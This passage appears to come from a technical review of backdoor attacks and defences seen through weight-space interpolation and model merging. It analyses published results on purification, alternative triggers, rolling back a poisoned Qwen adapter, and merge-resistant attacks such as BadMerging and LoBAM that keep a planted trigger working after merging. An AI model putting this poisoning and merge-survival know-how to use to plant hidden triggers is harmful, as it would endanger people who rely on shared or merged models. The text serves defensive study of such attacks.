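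Two purified models can be equally far from the backdoored one in weight space but need very different shares of it to restore the attack, so position on the ASR curve does not measure distance. Retraining also doesn't have to follow the straight path, because each step moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the loss on the retraining data. The curve is probably best treated as a warning sign. If mixing in a modest share of the backdoored model restores the attack, the purified model is likely to be fragile, but a flat curve does not guarantee that it is safe.

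Measuring the curve requires the original backdoored model and images with the real trigger. Researchers who planted the backdoor have both, but someone who downloads a purified model may have neither.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

All of these measurements used the trigger the attacker planted. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that patterns that look quite different can activate the same backdoor. They tested ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their attacks included BadNets, Blended, WaNet (which warps the image slightly) and Input-Aware (which uses a different trigger for each image).

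Their argument is based on what a trigger does to a network's features. For a given layer, let μ_clean be the average features of clean images and μ_trig the average for the same images with the trigger. The backdoor direction is

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖.

Abad and colleagues found that moving the last layer's features in this direction greatly increases the target class's score but has little effect on other classes' scores. A different change to the image could have the same effect if it moved the features in a similar direction. They call such a change an alternative trigger.

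They report that alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's ASR to the level of random guessing. The defences included fine-tuning and methods that try to correct the features directly. If this is right, a defence can break the link between one trigger pattern and the backdoor direction while leaving the network's response to that direction intact.

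The difficulty is that a small, deliberate change to an image can often push even a clean classifier towards a chosen class. Abad and colleagues found that a standard method for making such changes succeeded about as often as their own method. They use similarity to the backdoor direction to distinguish changes that exploit the backdoor from those that exploit an ordinary weakness in the classifier.

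This similarity is helpful but not conclusive. The backdoor direction raises the target class's score, so any change that raises that score may partly align with it. Abad and colleagues also define the backdoor region at one point as all features that the final layer assigns to the target class. That would include ordinary pictures of the target class, so an input could reach this region without activating a backdoor. The most convincing evidence would be the same search succeeding much more often on a purified model than on a clean model with the same architecture and training.

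An ASR curve for one trigger may understate how much of the backdoor remains along a path between two models. A mixture with an ASR of 2% for the planted trigger could still be vulnerable to other triggers. Testing alternative triggers at several values of α, with a clean model for comparison, would show how much the single-trigger curve misses.

### Rolling back a language model

In their language-model experiments, Xu and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,000 instruction examples, a tenth of which contained a trigger and a fixed target text. They then interpolated linearly between the weights from before and after this training, which is the same kind of mixing as partly rolling back a fine-tuned model.

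Xu and colleagues moved the fully poisoned model "a small distance back" along the poisoning update (β = 0.05), which reduced the attack success rate from 0.98 to 0.10. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 71.9 to 72.4. With 2,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so this half-point difference may not be a real improvement.

The wording suggests that β is the share of the update that they removed. If θ_pre and θ_pois are the weights before and after the poisoned training, the mixture is then

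θ = θ_pois − β(θ_pois − θ_pre), so α = 1 − β = 0.95.

If β were instead the share they kept, α would be 0.05 and the result would be unsurprising, because nearly all the weights would come from the clean model. The phrase "a small distance back" fits the first reading much better, but the conclusion depends heavily on that reading.

A flip at α = 0.95 would make this backdoor much more fragile than those in the image classifiers. Even after exact purification, the attack on CIFAR-10 began to return at an α of about 0.8. Linear mixing could explain a flip at 0.95 only if the clean model's margin against the attacker's output were 19 times the backdoored model's margin in favor of it. This is possible if the backdoored model's margin was small, which an ASR of 98% does not rule out.

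Another possible reason is that the language model has to produce a whole text instead of choosing one class. If the target text has 20 tokens and the model samples each correct token with probability 0.999, it produces the full text with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. If mixing lowers the probability for each token to 0.89, that falls to about 10%. A modest change at each token can therefore cause a large drop in ASR, although Xu and colleagues' result doesn't show whether this happened in Qwen.

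It is also unclear whether an ASR of 0.10 means that the backdoor has gone. Xu and colleagues call it the pre-poisoning baseline, but the eight Qwen models they trained the same way without poisoned examples all had an ASR of 0, so the remaining 10% may be a trace of the backdoor. It is also above their 5% limit for a successful removal. Most of the purified image classifiers had even lower ASRs before retraining restored the attack, so a low ASR would not be enough to show that this mixture is safe.

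Xu and colleagues present the result as an illustration rather than a defence. Interpolation has the advantage of needing no further training. They tried 17 versions of continued training on one backdoored Qwen model, and the smallest MMLU loss among those that met their 5% limit was 5.4 points. The same training lowered a clean model's score by 5.7 points, so the loss seems to come from the extra training rather than from removing the backdoor.

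The main obstacle is that interpolation requires the weights from before the poisoning. The company that trained the model may have them, but a user who downloaded only the final weights does not. Even the company would need to know when the poisoning began. If an attacker spreads 250 malicious documents evenly through the training data, the first appears on average after 0.4% of training. The last checkpoint certain to be clean would then be almost untrained, so going back to it would mean retraining the model.

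Rolling back is more practical when the backdoor entered during fine-tuning and the pre-trained model is trustworthy. Under the more likely reading of β, the attack on this Qwen model was already failing on most prompts when far more than 30% of the poisoned update remained, so it should also fail on most prompts for a user who kept 30%. This assumes that the ASR does not rise again closer to the clean model, which it would not under linear mixing.

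## The path between two backdoored models

Linear mixing predicts that a backdoor shared by two models will work everywhere on the straight line between them. Zhao and colleagues saw the attack fail along a curve, which does not test this prediction, and training on clean images probably explains much of their result. In the few measurements on straight lines, a backdoor present in both models stayed active throughout, although one model was always a further-trained version of the other. Measurements for two models with different backdoors are hard to find.

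### A curve between two backdoored classifiers

The two classifiers described in the opening section were VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues ran the same test on other pairs, including ResNets on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The networks in each pair had no shared pre-trained start. The quadratic curve between them can also be written as a straight line plus a bend:

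φ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B + 2t(1 − t)[θ_C − (θ_A + θ_B)/2].

The endpoints θ_A and θ_B stay fixed, and training changes only θ_C. Its aim is to minimise the average loss along the curve,

L(θ_C) = E[ℓ(φ(t))], with t drawn uniformly from 0 to 1,

where ℓ is the ordinary classification loss on clean images. No triggered images are involved.

If θ_C is the average of the endpoints, the path is straight. Training can lower the loss along the path by moving θ_C away from this average, because the straight line between separately trained networks usually passes through very high loss.

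The table compares one network on each curve with two other repairs that used the same number of clean images. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent. The ASR was at least 98% at every endpoint.

| Dataset and method | 2,500 images | 250 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, curve at t = 0.1 | 88 / 1.1 | 77 / 3.3 | 63 / 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | 84 / 1.5 | 74 / 1.9 | 46 / 2.8 |
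| CIFAR-10, pruning and retraining | 88 / 43 | 82 / 79 | 81 / 82 |
| SVHN, curve at t = 0.2 | 96 / 2.5 | 89 / 4.3 | 82 / 16 |
| SVHN, fine-tuning | 96 / 14 | 89 / 63 | 76 / 60 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was low along most of the curve between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9. Away from the ends, error on triggered images followed a similar trend to error on clean images. This suggests that the networks were classifying triggered images correctly rather than misclassifying them in other ways.

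A user who doesn't know the trigger can't check that t = 0.1 is safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing a point where clean accuracy is about 6 percentage points below the endpoint's, or 10 points if the user has only the small clean dataset for testing. A user who follows this advice would lose more accuracy than the best results in the table indicate.

### Position on the path or training on clean images?

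At t = 0.1, the network's weights are 81% θ_A, 18% θ_C and 1% θ_B, so the second backdoored model contributes almost nothing directly. Most of the change from θ_A comes from θ_C, which Zhao and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on clean images.

Fine-tuning a single backdoored model on the same CIFAR-10 images lowered the ASR about as much as the curve did. The curve's main advantage there was clean accuracy, which was 17 points higher with 50 images. On SVHN, the curve also removed the attack much more effectively, so it seems to do something that ordinary fine-tuning does not. But the comparison depends on the fine-tuning settings. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a learning rate of 0.01, fine-tuning left an ASR of about 40%.

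A test against an attacker who knew the defence gives the clearest evidence that the training data matter. This attacker trained two VGG networks and a curve between them on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, adjusting the endpoints as well as the curve. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time along the whole curve. The attacker then released only the endpoints, and the defender fitted a new curve between them on clean images. With 2,500 images, the network at t = 0.27 had 90% clean accuracy and an ASR of 3.8%. With 50 images, the figures were 75% and 5.6%.

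The same two endpoints therefore had one curve on which the backdoor always worked and another on which it mostly failed, which shows that the endpoints do not determine the ASR on a curve. The attacker still had some success, because the defender's curve was now safe mainly between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75. Neither curve is a good guide to the ASR on a straight line, because a straight line involves no further training.

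Zhao and colleagues report no ASR for the straight line between their models, even in the appendices. It would be hard to interpret anyway, because networks on that line may barely classify images. A network that gives every image the same label, for example, has an ASR of 100% if that label is the attacker's class and 0% otherwise.

Their test with random noise has a similar problem. They added noise to each CIFAR-10 endpoint, scaled to the difference between the two models' weights. Clean accuracy fell to 21–24%, while the ASR stayed above 90%. They conclude that random changes are unlikely to repair a model. That conclusion is reasonable, but the high ASR does not show that the backdoor survived, because a damaged network that gave most images the attacker's label would produce similar numbers.

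### A backdoored model and its fine-tuned copy

Someone with only one suspect model can make a second endpoint by fine-tuning it. Zhao and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images. The trigger no longer worked in the fine-tuned model, so only one endpoint was still backdoored. When they fitted a curve with 250 images, the ASR reached zero at t = 0.25, but clean accuracy there was lower than in the fine-tuned model. In that case, the user would have been better off keeping the fine-tuned model.

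*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* tests this version of the method against many more attacks. Its CIFAR-10 experiments use a ResNet-18 and give the defender 5% of the training images, all clean. The table gives ASRs in percent and includes the paper's own method, two-stage symmetry connectivity, which the next part explains.

| Attack and share of training data poisoned | No defence | Curve to a fine-tuned copy | Two-stage method |
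|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 10% | 93.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| BadNets, 5% | 88.7 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| BadNets, 1% | 74.7 | 18.1 | 1.3 |
| Blended, 10% | 99.8 | 97.9 | 8.8 |
| Blended, 5% | 99.6 | 99.0 | 10.5 |
| SSBA, 5% | 94.9 | 92.1 | 2.2 |
| WaNet, 10% | 96.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The BadNets result with 10% poisoning agrees well with Zhao and colleagues' findings, but the curve barely weakened the Blended attack. It also failed against BadNets on ImageNet100, a set of photographs with 100 classes, where the ASR stayed at 99.9% with 1% poisoning. Success against a simple patch in small images is therefore poor evidence that a curve will remove other backdoors.

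These failures don't directly contradict Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, because the second endpoint was a fine-tuned copy, not a separately trained model. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* attributes the failures to the two endpoints being in the same basin. For SSBA, the loss on poisoned images, measured with the attacker's labels, stayed low along the curve. This suggests that the backdoor survived fine-tuning and was present in both endpoints. If so, a shared backdoor can survive along the whole curve, even when the curve is fitted only on clean images.

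Another experiment also used a curved path, but both endpoints started from CLIP's pre-trained weights. The researchers fine-tuned the image encoder to plant a backdoor, then fitted a curve between the backdoored encoder and a version fine-tuned on clean data. The resulting encoder had an ASR of at least 96.6% in all ten tests, which covered five image datasets.

### Reordering the neurons first

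Two-stage symmetry connectivity tries to move the path out of the backdoored model's basin. It begins with a copy of the model and reorders the copy's neurons. Earlier uses of reordering matched similar neurons so that two networks could mix well, but this method does the opposite. In each layer l, it chooses the reordering P that maximises

Σ_i ‖x_i − P x_i‖²,

where x_i is the list of that layer's features for clean image i. The copy still computes exactly the same function, so it has the same backdoor and the same ASR as the original.

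The first stage fits a quadratic curve between the original and its reordered copy, using clean images, and takes the network at t = 0.4. This network has a high loss on poisoned images but has also lost some clean accuracy. The second stage reorders this network's neurons to match the original as closely as possible. It then fits another curve between the original and the reordered network, again on clean images, and takes the network at t = 0.4 to recover some of the accuracy.

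For ordinary classifiers, the researchers ran both stages three times, with light fine-tuning between rounds. They trained each curve for 200 epochs, a total of 1,200 epochs on the small clean dataset. Much of the repair may therefore come from training, as with Zhao and colleagues' method.

The reordering probably helps by damaging the backdoor before training begins. In the earlier example with two hidden units, the average of a network and its reordered copy gave zero for every input. A large network may not fail so completely, but mixing unrelated neurons is likely to disrupt its responses to both clean and triggered images. Fitting the curve on clean images then restores the ordinary responses, but nothing in that training restores the backdoor.

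The theorem compares upper bounds on the average loss along different curves, although the paper's abstract says the researchers prove that the method increases the loss on poisoned samples. If one pair of endpoints has more similar features in every layer than another pair, its bound is no higher. The theorem assumes that the outputs of the activation and loss functions can't change arbitrarily quickly, and that the curves have equally large bends. Reordering the copy to make its features less similar therefore raises the bound or leaves it unchanged.

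A higher upper bound does not guarantee a higher loss. If the bound rises from 1 to 10, the loss can still be 0.1. The same theorem shows that the bound also rises for clean images, so it does not explain why the method should weaken the backdoor more than it reduces clean accuracy. The method also chooses its reordering using clean images, which does not guarantee that features become less similar on poisoned ones. The evidence for the method is therefore almost entirely experimental.

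The paper counts an ASR below 15% as a success. The method met this standard against every attack tested on CIFAR-10, ImageNet100 and a set of German traffic signs, and also against attackers who had trained a backdoored curve in advance. However, the earlier retraining experiments by Min and colleagues show that a model with a low ASR can still relearn an attack quickly.

The cost in clean accuracy varies considerably, as these examples (in percent) show.

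| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, never backdoored | 93.1 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended with 5% poisoning | 93.7 | 90.1 |
| ImageNet100, never backdoored | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet100, Blended with 1% poisoning | 84.9 | 75.9 |
| Backdoored CLIP, CIFAR-10 without further training | 70.0 | 41.6 |
| Backdoored CLIP, Pascal VOC without further training | 71.2 | 75.1 |

The researchers fitted the CLIP curves on MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs that resembles Pascal VOC much more than CIFAR-10. They suggest that this made CLIP lose features it needed for CIFAR-10. The choice of clean data therefore affects which ordinary abilities the model keeps, as well as whether it keeps the backdoor.

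### Straight lines with the same backdoor at both ends

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) provide some direct evidence on straight-line paths in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, using a BadNets patch as the trigger. They started from newly initialised weights rather than a general pre-trained model.

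The researchers compared three successive versions of each network. The first was trained on poisoned data. They trained it further on clean images, using a method designed to preserve the backdoor, to produce the second. A defender then fine-tuned the second version on clean images to produce the third. The attack success rate stayed high along the straight lines between the first and second versions and between the second and third. Clean accuracy improved slightly along the line from the second version to the third.

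For comparison, Pham and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary backdoored model. Clean accuracy was stable along the straight line from that model to its fine-tuned version, while the attack success rate (ASR) gradually fell to nearly zero. Both results fit the linear-mixing prediction.

However, the conditions in this experiment favoured the backdoor's survival. Each version came from further training of the previous one, so the endpoints may have been closer together than two models that different people fine-tune separately. Pham and colleagues also looked for weights around which the loss is flat, which makes the attack less likely to fail partway along a line. An ordinary backdoor might therefore be less stable.

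There is also an indirect way to test two models fine-tuned separately from the same pre-trained weights. Suppose both learned from a dataset in which a share p of the examples has the trigger and the attacker's label. Let e be a mixture's error rate on this whole dataset, counting the attacker's labels as correct. Failed attacks contribute p(1 − ASR) to this error, so

ASR ≥ 1 − e/p.

If 10% of the data is poisoned and the mixture's error is 1%, the attack must succeed on at least 90% of the triggered examples in that dataset. If only 1% of the data is poisoned, the attack could fail on every triggered example without raising the error above 1%.

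Two such models will therefore keep a shared backdoor along the straight line between their weights if every mixture on that line fits the poisoned dataset well enough. Earlier experiments on fine-tuned models make this plausible, but they used ordinary data. The best prediction is that a backdoor shared by separately fine-tuned models survives along the line, but this needs a direct test.

### Straight lines between different backdoors

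The evidence is weaker still when each model has its own trigger. Zhao and colleagues joined two models trained on different poisoned datasets, and fitting a curve between them on clean images again removed the attack. But the difference they describe is the amount of poisoning, 30% for one model and 10% for the other, so the experiment doesn't show how two unrelated backdoors interact. The path was also not straight.

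Averaging two models with different triggers can leave both backdoors active, but this depends on how much weight each backdoor needs its own model to have. An equal average gives each model a weight of 0.5. If both backdoors need a weight of at least 0.7, neither works in the average. If one needs 0.3 and the other 0.7, only the first works.

The results for the purified image classifiers described earlier do not show which outcome is more likely, because purification may have changed how the classifiers respond to the trigger. If the two triggers are similar, such as patches in the same corner, each model might also partly respond to the other's trigger.

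A direct test would need to measure the ASR of each backdoor along the same straight line, using a separate set of triggered images for each. It should also record how often the mixtures give the correct answer, especially if the models share a trigger but have different target classes.

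## Backdoors in merged models

A merged model sits at a new point in weight space, and a backdoor that works at one point may fail at another. Ordinary backdoors often fail in merged models because the backdoored model supplies only a small share of the weights. Some researchers have used this dilution to clean backdoored models, but others have built backdoors that withstand it. One group trained pairs of models that each seem harmless when tested separately but produce a model with a working backdoor when averaged.

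### Where a merged model lies

The plain average of k models is

θ = (θ_1 + … + θ_k) / k.

The uniform average of two models is the midpoint of the linear path between them. If one of k models is backdoored, their uniform average lies on the linear path between that model and the average of the others, at α = 1/k. Adding clean models therefore moves the average towards the clean end of the path, but it also changes that endpoint, so the averages of two, three and four models do not lie on a single linear path.

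Task arithmetic instead adds scaled task vectors to the pre-trained weights. With Δ_i = θ_i − θ_pre and the same coefficient λ for every model, the merged weights are

θ = θ_pre + λ(Δ_1 + … + Δ_k) = (1 − kλ)θ_pre + λ(θ_1 + … + θ_k).

If λ = 1/k, the merged model is the plain average of the k fine-tuned models. For two models, any other value of λ generally puts the merged model off the line between them. A common choice is λ = 0.3, regardless of the number of models. The pre-trained weights then have a coefficient of 0.4 in a merge of two models and −0.8 in a merge of six.

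It is still possible to place such a model on a straight path that ends at the backdoored one. With six models, λ = 0.3 and a backdoor only in model B,

θ = 0.3θ_B + 0.7[θ_pre + (3/7)ΣΔ_i],

where the sum covers the five clean models. The backdoor share α is therefore 0.3, compared with about 0.17 in a plain average of six. But the other end of this path is itself a merged model, which nobody fine-tuned and which may not be linearly connected to θ_B. Task arithmetic therefore gives only indirect evidence about the path between two fine-tuned models.

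Other merging methods depart further from the linear path. TIES discards small weight changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative ones, while AdaMerging chooses a separate coefficient for each layer. Averaging the two factors of low-rank adapters separately also leaves the path, as the earlier example with reversed signs showed. *RogueMerge* (2026) points out that the person doing the merging sets the coefficients, so someone who supplies a backdoored model can't choose where the merged model will lie.

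### Averaging a backdoored text classifier with clean ones

Each purified image classifier described earlier was derived from the backdoored model at the other end of its path. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested the more common situation, in which the clean and backdoored models come from separate fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned copies of BERT-base on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. In most experiments, they poisoned 20% of the training data and used "negative" as the attacker's target label.

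The five attacks used different triggers. One inserted rare words, one inserted a whole sentence, one rewrote the input with a fixed sentence structure, one replaced words with synonyms, and one, BITE, used words already associated with the attacker's label. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for plain averages of one backdoored model with one or more clean ones. IMDB, Yelp and Amazon are other collections of reviews, and the clean models trained on them also classify sentiment.

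| Clean models in the average | α | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Synonyms | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 97.9 | 81.5 |
| SST-2 | 1/2 | 59.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
| IMDB | 1/2 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 83.9 | 89.9 | 64.3 |
| Yelp | 1/2 | 84.8 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 82.3 | 57.6 |
| Amazon | 1/2 | 78.0 | 23.9 | 55.6 | 68.8 | 52.2 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 1/3 | 53.8 | 30.5 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 50.5 |
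| IMDB and Amazon | 1/3 | 45.8 | 10.5 | 37.6 | 49.0 | 45.6 |
| Yelp and Amazon | 1/3 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 35.6 | 44.7 | 45.9 |
| IMDB, Yelp and Amazon | 1/4 | 13.1 | 5.1 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 42.9 |
| Clean SST-2 model alone | 0 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 |

The rows with α = 1/2 are direct measurements at the midpoint of a straight path between two models that started from the same pre-trained weights. Clean accuracy for these midpoint models was always between 90.9% and 93.1%, but ASR ranged from 24% to 99.5%. ASR depended on the clean model even when the attack was the same. The inserted sentence worked 99.4% of the time after averaging with the IMDB model and 23.9% with the Amazon model.

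Linear mixing may explain this. The flip point described earlier depends on how confident the two models are in their opposite answers. Two classifiers with the same architecture and similar training may be about equally confident, which would put the flip point near 0.5 for many inputs. The ASR curve would then be steepest near the midpoint, so modest differences in confidence could determine whether the attack works.

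The effect of training length fits this explanation. Arora and colleagues trained clean and backdoored models for three, six or nine epochs and averaged every combination. The ASR was highest, at 67.3%, for a backdoored model trained for nine epochs averaged with a clean one trained for three. Longer training usually makes a classifier more confident, so training the backdoored model for longer would move the flip point towards the clean end. But they did not measure the models' confidence, and the longer-trained model probably also moved further from the pre-trained weights.

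Dilution was more reliable with more clean models. Adding a second clean model to the average always lowered the ASR, and so did adding a third. Arora and colleagues also averaged a backdoored model with every pair from a set of eight Hugging Face sentiment classifiers, whose training they knew little about. The ASR fell considerably in these averages too.

The amount of poisoned training data had surprisingly little effect on the attack success rate (ASR). For the synonym attack, an average of six models had an ASR of 26.8% with 1% of the training data poisoned and 32.0% with 20% poisoned.

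### Several backdoors in one average

Those averages of six contained one clean model and five backdoored ones, each with a different kind of trigger. Arora and colleagues also averaged the five backdoored SST-2 models alone, which gave each backdoor a share of 1/5. The ASRs were 17.3%, 4.0%, 20.6%, 37.2% and 48.6%, in the same order as the table. Adding the clean model lowered them slightly, to 12.7%, 3.9%, 19.2%, 32.0% and 47.5%.

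This supports the earlier prediction that a model with a different trigger dilutes a backdoor much as a clean model would. All five models had the same target label, so conflicting targets don't explain the low ASRs. However, the average of all five isn't on the line between any two of them, and an equal average of two would leave each backdoor with a much larger share.

For averaging to dilute the backdoors, the triggers also had to differ. If several contributors had fine-tuned on the same poisoned dataset, their models would probably all respond to the same trigger, and averaging would not dilute the backdoor. Users of a merged model may not know whether this has happened, especially if the contributors all took their data from one public source.

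### What remains after dilution

The bottom row of the table shows that a model with no backdoor can have a high ASR. Arora and colleagues used only inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's, but the clean SST-2 model still gave the attacker's label to 41.4% of the inputs with BITE triggers. BITE inserts words that suggest a negative review, so some of these labels may be reasonable for the altered text.

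The clean model's ASR is therefore a better baseline than zero. The next table compares it with the average of six models on four datasets. OLID contains offensive and inoffensive posts, AG News contains news stories on four topics, and QNLI contains questions paired with sentences that may or may not answer them. Each figure is a percentage averaged over the five attacks.

| Dataset | Backdoored models | Average of six | Clean model |
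|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 |
| OLID | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 |
| AG News | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| QNLI | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 |

After merging, the ASR on OLID is high, at 50.5%, but only about 8 points above the clean model's. The ASR on QNLI is much lower but exceeds the clean model's by more, about 11 points. On AG News, an ordinary ASR test detects almost no trace of the backdoors. As with purified models, these results don't show how quickly the merged model could relearn the attack.

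### Ordinary backdoors in merged image models

Dilution also defeats many attacks on image classifiers. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) merged six CLIP image models, each fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights for a different task. The attacker supplied the CIFAR-100 model, and the other five classified cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. With task arithmetic, every task vector had a coefficient of 0.3.

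The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on triggered CIFAR-100 images. The TrojanNN and Dynamic Backdoor attacks optimise the trigger instead of using a fixed pattern.

| Attack | Attacker's model alone | Task arithmetic | TIES | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| BadNets | 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Label-consistent | 89.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TrojanNN | 100 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
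| Dynamic Backdoor | 100 | 20.9 | 12.9 | 28.3 |
| BadMerging | 100 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 99.5 |

The first four attacks did poorly after merging, although three of them worked on every triggered image in the attacker's own model. The ASR of BadNets fell from 100% in that model to 5% in the merged model, which is at α = 0.3 on the path derived above, where the clean end is itself a merged model. This result is consistent with an attack that stays weak over much of the path, but a single point can't show where the ASR begins to rise.

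Zhang and colleagues also tested plain averages of models fine-tuned for the same task, which do lie at α = 1/k. As they added models, the ASR of the existing attacks quickly fell to zero. The average was also more accurate on clean images than the best single model, even when it combined only two models. People who merge models to improve accuracy may therefore remove a simple backdoor without knowing it was there.

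To find out why the attacks failed, Zhang and colleagues plotted the features of triggered images while varying the coefficient of the attacker's task vector. At a coefficient of 1, the features formed a compact cluster that the model assigned to the attacker's class. As the coefficient fell to 0, they steadily left the cluster and spread out according to the images' real content. The tests of cross-task linearity used ordinary data, so these plots add useful evidence that features of triggered images can also mix in an orderly way, but they do not measure how closely the features follow a straight line.

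### Backdoors that survive a range of coefficients

BadMerging is an attack whose trigger works over a wide range of merging coefficients. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with five merging methods, and its attack success rate was above 96% with all of them. The rate also stayed high as they merged more models with task arithmetic.

| Models merged | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
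| ASR on the attacker's own task | 100% | 99.9% | 98.1% | 92.5% |
| ASR on another contributor's task | 97.2% | 97.3% | 96.3% | 93.8% |

In the second row, the attacker again supplied the CIFAR-100 model but targeted the merged model's car recognition. The attacker had a few pictures of the target car and did not know which other cars the task included. The merged model still gave triggered pictures of other cars the attacker's label more than 90% of the time. One untrustworthy model can therefore put at risk tasks that its supplier never trained it for.

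Clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoor. When six models were merged, average accuracy across the tasks was 76.5% with a clean CIFAR-100 model and 76.4% with the backdoored one. BadMerging also kept an attack success rate above 90% in plain averages of models for the same task, while the effect of ordinary attacks disappeared.

The attack can succeed even when the models mix linearly. It survives at a small α if the backdoored model strongly favours the attacker's class, or if the clean model only weakly disfavours it. BadMerging relies on both, since its trigger also works on the merged model without the attacker's contribution. This resembles the endpoint pair described earlier in which both models respond to the same trigger.

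An earlier version of the attack failed on some images at intermediate coefficients, even though the trigger worked at 0 and 1. It is more likely that the image features did not mix exactly linearly, so the curvature of the path had some effect even here. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a non-linear boundary around the attacker's class. That is hard to accept for these models because the text encoder is fixed, which makes each class score a linear function of the image features. If those features mixed exactly linearly, a trigger that worked at both ends would also work everywhere in between, as with any shared backdoor.

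### Low-rank adapters

An attacker who lacks the resources to fine-tune every weight may instead train a low-rank adapter, whose rank determines its number of trainable parameters. In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that this made the BadMerging attack much less effective. They merged six models based on ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP image model, with one model supplied by the attacker.

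| | Full fine-tuning | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, attacker's own task | 98.6% | 46.8% | 57.3% | 58.6% |
| Distance from pre-trained weights | 129.4 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| ASR, another contributor's task | 98.3% | 30.4% | 35.3% | 41.9% |
| Distance from pre-trained weights | 171.7 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 9.2 |

Yin and colleagues suggest that adapters change the weights too little to give the backdoor enough strength, but the size of the change can't be the whole explanation. The rank-4 model for the attacker's own task had moved only about 1/31 as far as the fully fine-tuned one, but its attack still worked almost half the time. In the previous experiment, every weight in the BadNets model's image encoder could be trained, yet its attack almost disappeared.

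LoBAM restores the attack by enlarging the difference between a backdoored model and a clean one. The uploaded model therefore lies on the straight line from the clean model through the ordinary backdoored model, beyond the backdoored one. Merging then shrinks the difference back towards its ordinary size. On CIFAR-100, Yin and colleagues report an ASR above 98% for both kinds of target task, compared with at most 57% for the next best attack.

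α alone is therefore a weak basis for estimating safety. A share of 1/6 is a model's weight in the merge, but neither that share nor the model's own ASR measures how strong its backdoor was before merging.

### How much of the attack comes from the trigger itself?

If the trigger can fool even a clean classifier, the ASR of a merged model includes attacks that would have worked without any backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' results show how important this is for BadMerging. The table gives the ASR of its trigger, in percent, on three merged models made with task arithmetic.

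| Merged model | CIFAR-100 images | Car images |
|---|---|---|
| Without the attacker's CIFAR-100 model | 96.4 | 61.1 |
| With a CIFAR-100 model that has no backdoor training | 18.2 | 48.4 |
| With the backdoored CIFAR-100 model | 98.1 | 96.3 |

When the merge included an ordinary CIFAR-100 model, the ASR on CIFAR-100 was 18.2%. The backdoor adds about 80 points over a similar merge of this kind, largely by removing the protection that normal fine-tuning would provide. It adds less than two points over a merge with no CIFAR-100 model, where the trigger worked on 96.4% of images even though nothing came from the attacker. That merge had no fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, which may be why it was so vulnerable.

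This comparison depends on the merging method. With TIES, the trigger's attack success rate (ASR) was 52.3% without backdoor training and 99.3% with it, a difference of 47 points. For the attack on car images with task arithmetic, the difference was 48 points. Reporting only the final ASRs, which are all above 96%, would hide these differences.

*From Parameters to Feature Space* reports an even higher ASR before merging. It uses a similar merge of six CLIP models, where the attacker controls the CIFAR-100 model and the target class is a type of car. The individual car model should therefore be clean, but it already has an ASR of 79.3% for the BadMerging trigger, compared with 98.4% for the merged model. For LoBAM, the ASR is 54.3% for the individual car model and 86.1% for the merged model.

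Based on these numbers, much of the attack seems to work as an ordinary adversarial pattern, meaning a change to the input that fools even a model with no planted backdoor. Exactly how much is unclear, because the merged model differs from the individual car model in several ways, including lower clean accuracy on cars caused by merging. The best comparison would use the same merge and trigger but replace the attacker's CIFAR-100 model with a clean one.

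The paper also measures how often the trigger changes a model's prediction on the other tasks, and counts this as a form of ASR even if the new prediction isn't the attacker's class. In the individual models for scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets, none of which came from the attacker, the BadMerging trigger changed between 31% and 56% of predictions. A change in prediction is therefore poor evidence that a backdoor has spread to another task, because the trigger may disrupt any model.

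*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) attributes the threat to an attacker's ability to inspect the shared pre-trained model. This explanation fits the measurements well. Merging is possible because all contributors start from the same public weights. Those weights also give the attacker a good approximation to fine-tuned models they have never seen, so a pattern that fools the pre-trained model may also fool many of them.

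What a high ASR near the clean end of the path between two models means depends on the trigger. With a simple fixed trigger, it suggests that a small share of the backdoored model is enough to activate the backdoor. With an optimised trigger, the clean model itself may be vulnerable, so removing the backdoored model entirely might not solve the problem. An ASR curve should therefore include the clean endpoint, measured with the same trigger.

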